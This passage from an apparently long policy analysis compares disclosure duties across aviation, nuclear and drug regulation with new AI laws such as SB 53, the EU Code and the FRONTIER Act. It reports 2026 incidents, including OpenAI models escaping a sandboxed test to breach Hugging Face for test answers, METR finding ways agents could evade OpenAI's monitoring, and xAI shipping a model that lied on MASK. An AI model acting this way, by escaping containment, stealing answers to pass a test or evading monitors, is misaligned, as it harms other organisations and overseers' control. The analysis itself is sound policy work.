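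Under the 2021 agreement in the criminal case, Boeing had to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which $243.6 million was a criminal penalty and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. The government would drop a charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States if Boeing complied with the agreement for three years. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot and the only person prosecuted. Boeing's admissions bind the company, but no court has found that any individual committed a crime.

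In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the government made a new agreement that involved no conviction, and O'Connor dismissed the case that November. Some of the victims' families opposed the outcome throughout.

An earlier ruling in the case shows how much evidence a but-for test requires. To decide whether the passengers were legally victims of Boeing's crime, O'Connor had to consider what the FAA would have required had it known the truth, whether foreign airlines would have followed its lead, and whether better-trained pilots would have saved the planes. In October 2022 he found that the deaths would not have happened without the conspiracy. He could reconstruct this chain of events only because two crashes had occurred and investigators had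 examined them in detail. A regulator considering an omission before any accident would have much less evidence.

### The 2020 aviation law

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires makers of large passenger planes to give the FAA "safety critical information," even where the FAA has delegated certification to their own employees. The law lists much of this information, including two items that describe MCAS almost exactly. If a system moves the controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew, companies must disclose how it works and how it can fail. They must also disclose poor handling that would break the rules if software did not correct it.

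The list also has a broader entry, for any failure or operating condition that the company anticipates or has concluded would be "hazardous" or "catastrophic." Those words have established meanings in aviation. A catastrophic failure is roughly one that would kill many people and usually destroy the plane, and designers must reduce its expected frequency to less than once in a billion flight hours. The duty still applies if the company discovers something new after the FAA approves a plane. A company that knowingly breaks it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

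The 2012 simulator test shows where the general entry could still fail. The test pilot thought the outcome was catastrophic, but Boeing as a company had not reached that conclusion about the design, so a lawyer could argue that it never "concluded" anything it had to disclose. Under both the general entry and the 1987 nuclear rule, a company that avoids forming a view of its own bad evidence may avoid the duty to report it.

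### Open standards and listed categories

The duties fall along a range:

| Duty | What the company must report | Who judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| North Anna ruling (1976) | Facts a reasonable staff member should consider | The agency, objectively |
| 10 CFR 50.9, volunteered information | Facts the company has identified as significant | The company |
| 10 CFR 50.72 | Listed events at reactors | The agency, in advance |
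| 21 CFR 312.32 | Serious, unexpected harms the drug may have caused | Mostly the company |
| 2020 aviation law | Listed system details, plus failures the company considers severe | Congress in advance, and the company |

A list is easier to obey and to enforce. A company can train staff to recognize the listed events, and an inspector can check whether it reported them on time. A list also leaves less room for biased judgment, because the person who sees the event does not have to decide whether it matters. Lists suit events that are easy to recognize and that experts already understand. But someone has to foresee an event to list it. Congress could describe a system like MCAS so precisely only because it wrote the law after the crashes.

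Companies can also follow a list of what to report while ignoring an obvious danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes research that found formal compliance alongside "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. An open standard makes this harder because a company cannot justify withholding information by saying that nobody asked for it.

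The FDA had narrowed its threshold and given examples, yet most of the sampled drug reports were still useless. This complicates the usual view that vague standards cause over-disclosure and precise ones prevent it. The nuclear list also produced reports that the nuclear regulator did not need. As with patents, the effort of reporting and the penalty for an omission seem to matter at least as much as the wording of the duty. However, the three regimes do not offer a controlled comparison, because their industries, penalties and reporting procedures differ.

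Gailmard, Spence and colleagues are more cautious about reporting duties for AI. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, they argue that broad or ambiguous duties could discourage reporting or swamp the system with poor data. At first, they would require reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser harms to voluntary reporting. This is sensible for their subject, harm that occurs after companies release a model. An injury or a large financial loss is fairly easy to define, and many different users and businesses might have to report one.

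The case for a list alone is less convincing for results from a developer's own tests. These come from a handful of companies with specialist staff, so a regulator could discuss doubtful cases with them directly. The most important result may also be one nobody has thought to list, such as a model behaving differently when it suspects a test. A short list of known dangers backed by an open standard, which the NRC has used since the 1970s, would suit these results better. But the standard would have to be objective, as in North Anna, because the subjective version adopted in 1987 would let the company decide which unexpected results were significant enough to report.

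### What frontier AI lacks

The older industries have settled methods for producing the evidence they report. Aviation software has to meet the DO-178C standard, which requires companies to document the software throughout its life and trace each part of it, as Kierans and colleagues explain. Drug trials compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. A regulator who receives a result from either process knows roughly how the company obtained it. AI has no settled method of testing for dangerous capabilities, so a developer would have to report its method along with each result.

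Settled methods are not enough, though. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do. Careful checks that software meets its specification won't reveal that the specification relies on a single sensor, or that pilots will react more slowly than the designers assumed.

AI also has no long record of failures. Engineers can say which reactor events tend to precede an accident because plants have reported them for decades, and doctors know which liver injuries usually come from drugs. Regulators can use this experience to list what must be reported, and a reasonable expert can use it to judge how worried to be. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic risks are less clear for AI than for nuclear power. Gailmard and colleagues add that there is no standard way to track how people use AI and what happens as a result. Two competent AI specialists might therefore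 disagree about whether an odd test result matters, whereas two nuclear inspectors would agree about a leaking pipe.

AI also lacks an agreed scale of severity. In an aircraft safety assessment, "catastrophic" refers to a defined outcome with a maximum acceptable probability. AI developers use the word in their safety policies, but they set their own thresholds. If a law required developers to report "catastrophic" findings, different companies would report different things about similar models.

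An AI regulator could already borrow the drug rule's idea of an unexpected harm. It requires only a written account of the risks the company has acknowledged, which anyone can compare with a new result. Developers could file such an account for each model before testing ends. If the model then succeeded at a task the developer had predicted it would fail, the developer would have to report the result, even if specialists still disagreed about how dangerous the task was. Companies could avoid reporting by listing every conceivable risk in advance, so the regulator would have to insist on specific predictions, such as which tasks the model will fail and how often.

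## What AI laws and bills require developers to disclose

California requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and forbids them to mislead people about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, the European Union has a more demanding code, and members of Congress have proposed several federal bills. California's law imposes no general duty to volunteer an adverse result simply because a regulator would consider it important. The European code comes closest to imposing such a duty.

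### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

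This definition excludes some adverse results. The cyber entry covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful oversight, so a test showing that the model makes human hackers far more effective would probably fall outside it.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own safety policy, along with their results. This duty has no materiality threshold, because it applies to every such assessment. But the developer writes the policy, so it largely decides what to assess. A summary could also report that a model stayed below a danger threshold without mentioning that one run in eight was alarming, and it need not cover tests outside the policy.

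California law requires a large developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. The law sets no minimum for how many assessments the developer must do or how thorough they must be. The developer must describe its approach to internal risks in its safety policy and follow that policy, so it can't skip an assessment it has promised, but it will have little to summarize if the policy promises few assessments.

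The law's closest match to the Opinion 280 test is its ban on any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Like the main anti-fraud rule in securities law, the ban covers half-truths but not pure omissions. However, the required summaries make it hard for a large developer to release a model without making some statements that a court could test.

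A developer can violate the ban without knowing its statement was misleading, because the exemption for good-faith statements also requires that they were reasonable in the circumstances. In this respect the ban is stricter than the adverse-authority rule, which excuses a lawyer who sincerely failed to see a case's relevance. But the exemption depends on how reasonably the developer behaved, while Opinion 280 concerns how a reasonable judge would react. A developer that consulted good experts and followed a sensible procedure might therefore qualify even if a regulator later felt misled.

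The law doesn't define "materially" or specify whose judgment counts. A court could ask what a reasonable official at the Office of Emergency Services would think, but those officials handle disasters and may know little about elicitation. It could instead consider the public, which reads the published summaries. Opinion 280 would at least settle that the test concerns the person who has to use the information.

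Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are limited to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of that revenue. If investigators caught one violation in ten, hiding a result would cost at most $100,000 on average, far less than the company could gain by releasing a major model on time.

The law may do more to raise the chance of detection. It protects employees responsible for managing catastrophic risk if they tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), adds that every California employee is protected when reporting a suspected violation of the law. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but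 it must explain the redactions where it safely can and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator who received a tip would have that version to check.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. OpenAI had been testing their offensive cyber abilities with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without anyone telling them to.

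Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, asked whether state law required OpenAI to report this and concluded that it arguably did not. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report a "critical safety incident," which the three laws define identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
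- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the first three did not apply. The fourth applies only if all of its several elements are present.

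The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, so they may have deceived the company. Arnold and Llerena point out that the models may only have been using every available means to solve the task. The public accounts did not reveal whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

The breach happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a contained environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so they thought this element was arguably met.

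They considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to establish. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and this breach did not come close to killing 50 people. A regulator could reply that the law counts evading control as one way a model can cause a catastrophe, and that these models had just evaded control. That is reasonable, but a company's lawyers could still make a respectable case for not reporting.

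The importance question in Opinion 280 would be much easier to answer. A reasonable regulator would want to know that a developer's models had escaped a test and attacked another company. OpenAI knew about the event by the time it made its announcement, so the difference comes entirely from the threshold.

The ban on misleading statements might have applied if OpenAI had assured California that its test environments were secure without mentioning the breach. But the law doesn't require such a statement after every escape.

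Reporting deadlines also vary. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen describe New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as very similar to California's, apart from a 72-hour deadline and a requirement for more detailed safety policies.

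A mandatory report could contain very little. California's incident form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a reportable incident, a "short and plain" description and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer that later learns more "may" amend its report but does not have to. Patent applicants, by contrast, must correct the record when they discover an earlier statement was wrong.

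Arnold and Llerena write that to judge how worrying the breach was, a government would need to know how hard the environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether there had been earlier warnings. If the environment was badly built, the escape is stronger evidence about OpenAI's security than about the models. A regulator would not be able to tell from a one-paragraph report whether that was the case.

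They also object that the definition is circular. A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an incident shows increased risk, until someone has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, so the law should not make reporting depend on what the investigation finds.

### Reporting what would change the government's view

Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on what is most likely to update the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would include unexpected information, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary, and the Hugging Face breach would easily qualify.

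The proposal is close to the importance question, but it depends more on what the regulator already believes. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model can help design a new type of weapon at 1%, and a test result raises this to 5%. The model probably still can't do it, but the estimated risk is five times as high. Another result might raise the regulator's confidence that the model can help with a known weapon from 90% to 91%, which would change very little. Arnold and Llerena likewise expect some kinds of events to become less important to report once people understand them.

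A developer can't apply this test without knowing what the regulator expects. Predictions filed before testing would give both sides a common starting point. Even an expected result might matter, though. If the regulator already thinks a safeguard is weak, proof that it fails may not surprise anyone but could give the regulator the grounds it needs to act. How much a result is likely to change the regulator's view is therefore a better guide to which results to report first than to which ones a developer may omit.

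A broad reporting duty might send the regulator too many reports of trivial events. Arnold and Llerena would limit this by requiring only a little information about most incidents and more demanding reports about a narrower group. They would also use periodic reports for less urgent matters and let agencies revise the categories. Because California's fines are modest, developers also have less reason than patent applicants to protect themselves by reporting everything.

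Arnold and Llerena warn against duties that begin only when a developer carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the developer has a reason to skip it or do it badly. Polinsky and Shavell analyzed the same incentive problem for product testing. California's duty to submit summaries of "any assessment" of internal risks has this weakness. Setting minimum requirements would reduce the problem, as would letting companies combine and anonymize some reports, so that a developer is not put at a disadvantage for looking harder for risks than its rivals.

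### Europe's model reports

The European Union's AI Act applies to models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Most leading developers have chosen to comply through a Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Code covers help with cyberattacks as well as attacks that a model carries out autonomously, and it adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks.

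A company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the European market. In the report, the company must justify why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.3, it must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, and explain how it elicited the model's abilities and scored the tests. "Relevant" is a much lower threshold than "material," and closer to the Social Security Administration's requirement to submit everything that "relates" to a claim. A developer that left out an alarming run in a weapons test would struggle to argue that the run was irrelevant.

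The company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If one of a test's eight runs was alarming, five random samples would include it 62.5% of the time. With one alarming run among 100, the chance would fall to 5%. Random samples show what a typical run looked like, but they usually miss rare behavior. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring the company to add any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk. This requirement is a materiality test for individual runs, though the company makes the first judgment about which ones qualify.

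Measure 7.6 requires the company to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Such grounds might come from new abilities after further training, access to new tools, a serious incident, a near miss or evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate.

Like the definition of an adverse result, this duty depends on the safety claim the developer has made. The words "reasonable grounds" make the duty partly objective. A company with plainly worrying evidence can't excuse itself by saying it never drew the obvious conclusion, though it might be able to under the 1987 nuclear rule.

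But a result can be important without undermining the company's whole justification. Suppose a company argued that a model was safe because it failed a weapons test and because strong filters would block dangerous requests. If the model later passed the test, the company could say that the filters still made the risk acceptable. Cyrus reasoned similarly when he left out McGhee because he had decided it didn't defeat his argument. The AI Office might disagree about the filters, but it can do so only if it knows about the new result. This disclosure gap is smaller for a company's most capable models, because the Code generally requires the company to update its reports on them at least every six months.

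Kodama and Chen also set out the Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send further reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. These reports must analyze the root cause and describe the chain of events, which is much of the information Arnold and Llerena wanted about the Hugging Face breach. An incident like that seems to count as a serious cybersecurity breach even though nobody was hurt.

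The penalties are also much heavier than California's. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules only in August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will interpret words such as "relevant" and "materially undermined."

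### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that they wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state ones.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a report on each new model, including the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Section 4(e) would forbid them to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in this report, or "convey a false impression," about any subject the report has to cover. The ban on false impressions is very close to the misled question. A developer would violate it by describing seven failed attempts and knowingly leaving out the successful eighth.

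Unlike California's ban, section 4(e) does not contain the word "materially," so a developer could in theory violate it by creating a false impression about something trivial. It is otherwise weaker, because it covers only the published model report, whereas California's ban covers any statement about catastrophic risk. A misleading confidential summary sent to the regulator would not violate section 4(e), though a general federal law against lying to the government could still apply.

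The word "knowingly" is a bigger weakness. If the employee who wrote the report had never heard of the eighth attempt, the developer could argue, much as the county did in Massey, that it had not knowingly misled anyone. Unlike the North Anna ruling, the bill's definitions don't settle whether a company knows whatever its employees know.

The July bill deals better with incidents. It uses California's four categories but drops the injury requirement for theft of a model's weights and for loss of control. The Hugging Face breach would probably have counted as a loss of control under the bill, although Arnold and Llerena warn that the term is hard to pin down. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This avoids a weakness of the 2020 aviation law, because a developer that knew the facts could not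 delay the deadline by avoiding a conclusion.

Every three months, large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of "an assessment" of the risks from internal use. The change from California's "any assessment" seems to mean that a developer must have an assessment to summarize. The department's regulations would largely determine how much effort the developer must put into it.

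The bill addresses omissions most directly in its rules for auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organization. This auditor would report at least every six months on whether the developer was managing catastrophic risk adequately. The auditor's lead assessor would certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information."

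This certificate covers any material omission, even if nothing the auditor said was misleading, so it is broader than a test that asks whether someone was misled. But the bill doesn't define "material" in this context, and the duty falls on the auditor instead of the company that has the evidence. The auditor can demand any records it reasonably needs, but it may not know that a particular test exists, so it could sign a false certificate in good faith if the developer concealed a bad result. The auditor would break the bill's separate ban on misrepresentation only if it knowingly left out something material.

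The developer has its own duty to avoid material omissions, which it can breach unknowingly. But this duty applies to a follow-up report, which mainly sets out the auditor's findings and the developer's response, so a test result the auditor never saw might not belong in it. Requiring a senior person at the developer to sign the same certificate about the evidence given to the auditor would close much of this gap.

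An auditor would also have to file a supplemental report within seven days if it decided that new information had invalidated its earlier findings, or that a statement in a developer's follow-up report was now inaccurate or materially misleading. This duty to update is useful but has the same limit, because the auditor can respond only to information it has.

Developers that broke these rules would pay up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Leaving a false impression uncorrected for 90 days could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models below that threshold, the duties would not cover those models.

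The main duties in these laws and the July bill differ on all four parts of a disclosure duty:

| Duty | Trigger | Knowledge | Threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, statements | Making a statement about catastrophic risk | Not required, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt | Materially false or misleading | $1 million per violation |
| California, risk summaries | Releasing a model, or a quarterly deadline for internal use | Covers assessments the developer has done | None, but only summaries | $1 million per violation |
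| California, New York and Illinois, incidents | A critical safety incident | Discovery of the incident, in California | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception showing increased catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation in California |
| EU Code, model reports | Putting a model on the market | Covers results the developer has | Relevant to understanding the risks | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
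| EU Code, updates | New evidence or changes to the model | Reasonable grounds | Justification materially undermined | 3% of revenue or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act, model reports | Releasing a model | Knowing | Inaccurate statement or false impression | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | A critical safety incident | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Listed events, mostly without an injury requirement | $1 million per violation per day |
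| FRONTIER Act, auditor's certificate | An audit report at least every six months | Knowing, for the ban on omissions | Any material information | Loss of the auditor's license |

### The newer bills and the White House accord

By December 2026, Congress had three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), DLA Piper warned that an earlier federal draft could displace the three state laws on frontier developers.

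The bills would give the regulator different roles, and the comparison with lawyers fits some of them better than others. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator would decide individual applications, much as a judge does in a one-sided hearing. This would make a materiality test easier to apply, because there would be a specific decision to which a result could be material.

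The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. These evaluators would rely less on the developer's own results, except where they could not reproduce them. The bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Its sponsors were still inviting comments on the wording in November.

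The MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations. Under either bill, developers would often disclose results to an auditor before, or instead of, the government. A materiality test for these bills would therefore have to cover both what developers tell auditors and what auditors tell the government.

Some companies have voluntarily agreed to outside audits. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would hire auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. The White House is due to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

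The accord's deadlines don't establish which adverse results a company must show its auditor, and there is no statutory fine for breaking a voluntary commitment. But the accord could still have legal consequences in California. If a developer hid an alarming result from its auditor and then announced that the auditor had approved its management of catastrophic risk, the announcement could be a materially misleading statement under SB 53.

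## What AI developers have disclosed and withheld

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Anthropic was less sure in a private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both versions. The difference became public because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, which reviewed the report in November.

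### A speed-up just below the threshold

The factor of two mattered because of Anthropic's own safety policy. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold is progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI a plausible cause of the increase.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 15, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that calling this roughly two would have told readers more than calling it less than two.

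Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But the uncertainty was much larger than the gap of 0.03. METR later analyzed newer data and estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The statement was a half-truth about the threshold, and a regulator who relied on "not yet" in August could fairly have felt misled on learning that Anthropic itself thought the answer might be "already."

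In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Some of the change since August was presumably real progress.

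METR had found a different problem in the previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly based on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate because the survey's sample was too small and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. The miscounted answer would therefore not matter under but-for materiality, but it could matter to someone deciding how much to trust the survey, since one answer is a noticeable share of a small sample.

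### The evidence only METR saw

Alongside its November review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

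Readers could check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could share its main conclusions, and it had the right to reveal the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

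These terms better address whether readers are misled than whether the missing evidence is important. A reader who knows that evidence is missing has not been misled, but still can't weigh it. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for a second expert to see it.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. The reason is also convenient for a company with competitors. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. Outsiders can't tell how much each consideration influenced a particular redaction.

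Both reasons are much weaker as arguments against confidential disclosure to a government. In November Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4 that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off." A parliamentary committee is not a safety regulator, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would refuse one. In the letter, White praised the company's work with AISI, the British government's testing body, but did not say whether AISI had seen the evidence.

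*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR's table would make a subpoena easier to write because it describes evidence that lawmakers would otherwise not know to ask for.

Evaluators don't always face redactions on this scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions that METR noted in the text, the four companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. That subject probably exposed fewer trade secrets than a study of how Anthropic trains its models.

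### What outside evaluators may publish

The terms of access vary even between reviews of the same document. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

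A veto weakens a favorable review even when the company doesn't use it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, the public might never have known it existed. As in Dye's account of silence, outsiders couldn't then have drawn any conclusion from its absence.

Anthropic announced better terms on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

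| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment section | The internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, though Anthropic could refuse requests | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could reveal |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions but no veto |
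| Other evaluators at Anthropic | Less than METR | More limits on publication |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Adverse findings can be published under such terms. On October 22, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported several ways that an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. The report also revealed that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, when the three-week exercise began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such training for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

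All of these arrangements are voluntary. They also depend on the company's employees, because an evaluator with a few weeks and an agreed scope needs them to point out what is worth examining.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

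The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Neither account identifies a test result that OpenAI hid, so the dispute isn't evidence that it withheld one. The accounts also conflict less than they seem to. An employee could break a confidentiality policy by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needed to know, and a company has legitimate reasons to control how its secrets are shared. Outsiders can't judge whether the response was fair without seeing the messages and the policy.

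Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. California's whistleblower protections may not help them, because those cover warnings to the attorney general and federal authorities, and METR is a private nonprofit. A law that relied on outside evaluators to find adverse results would need to protect the employees who talk to them.

### Google's Deep Think and other disputed claims

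On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened when The Midas Project, which tracks such policies, asked whether Google had published new evaluations.

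A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model and its test results. Gallagher infers from the card that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

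If so, Google's first answer was wrong, and for seven days the public could see only an older model's evaluations. But nothing in the episode shows that Google hid a bad result. It had promised to run new evaluations, and by its own account it did. A high score on abstract puzzles also isn't evidence that a model can help make a weapon. The episode is better evidence that a safety claim means little to people who don't know which model the company tested.

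That February, OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as having high cyber capability. The introduction to its safety report referred to "activating associated safeguards," but on page 29 OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not meet the standard in its own policy. It argued that the policy was ambiguous, and that the safeguards in question were meant only for models that could also act independently for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. A careful reader could find the admission, but someone who read only the introduction would have had the wrong impression. Alaska's judges objected to something similar when Cyrus cited McGhee without showing which of his arguments it counted against.

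A company can disclose a test result without acting on it. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

### Disclosures against a company's interest

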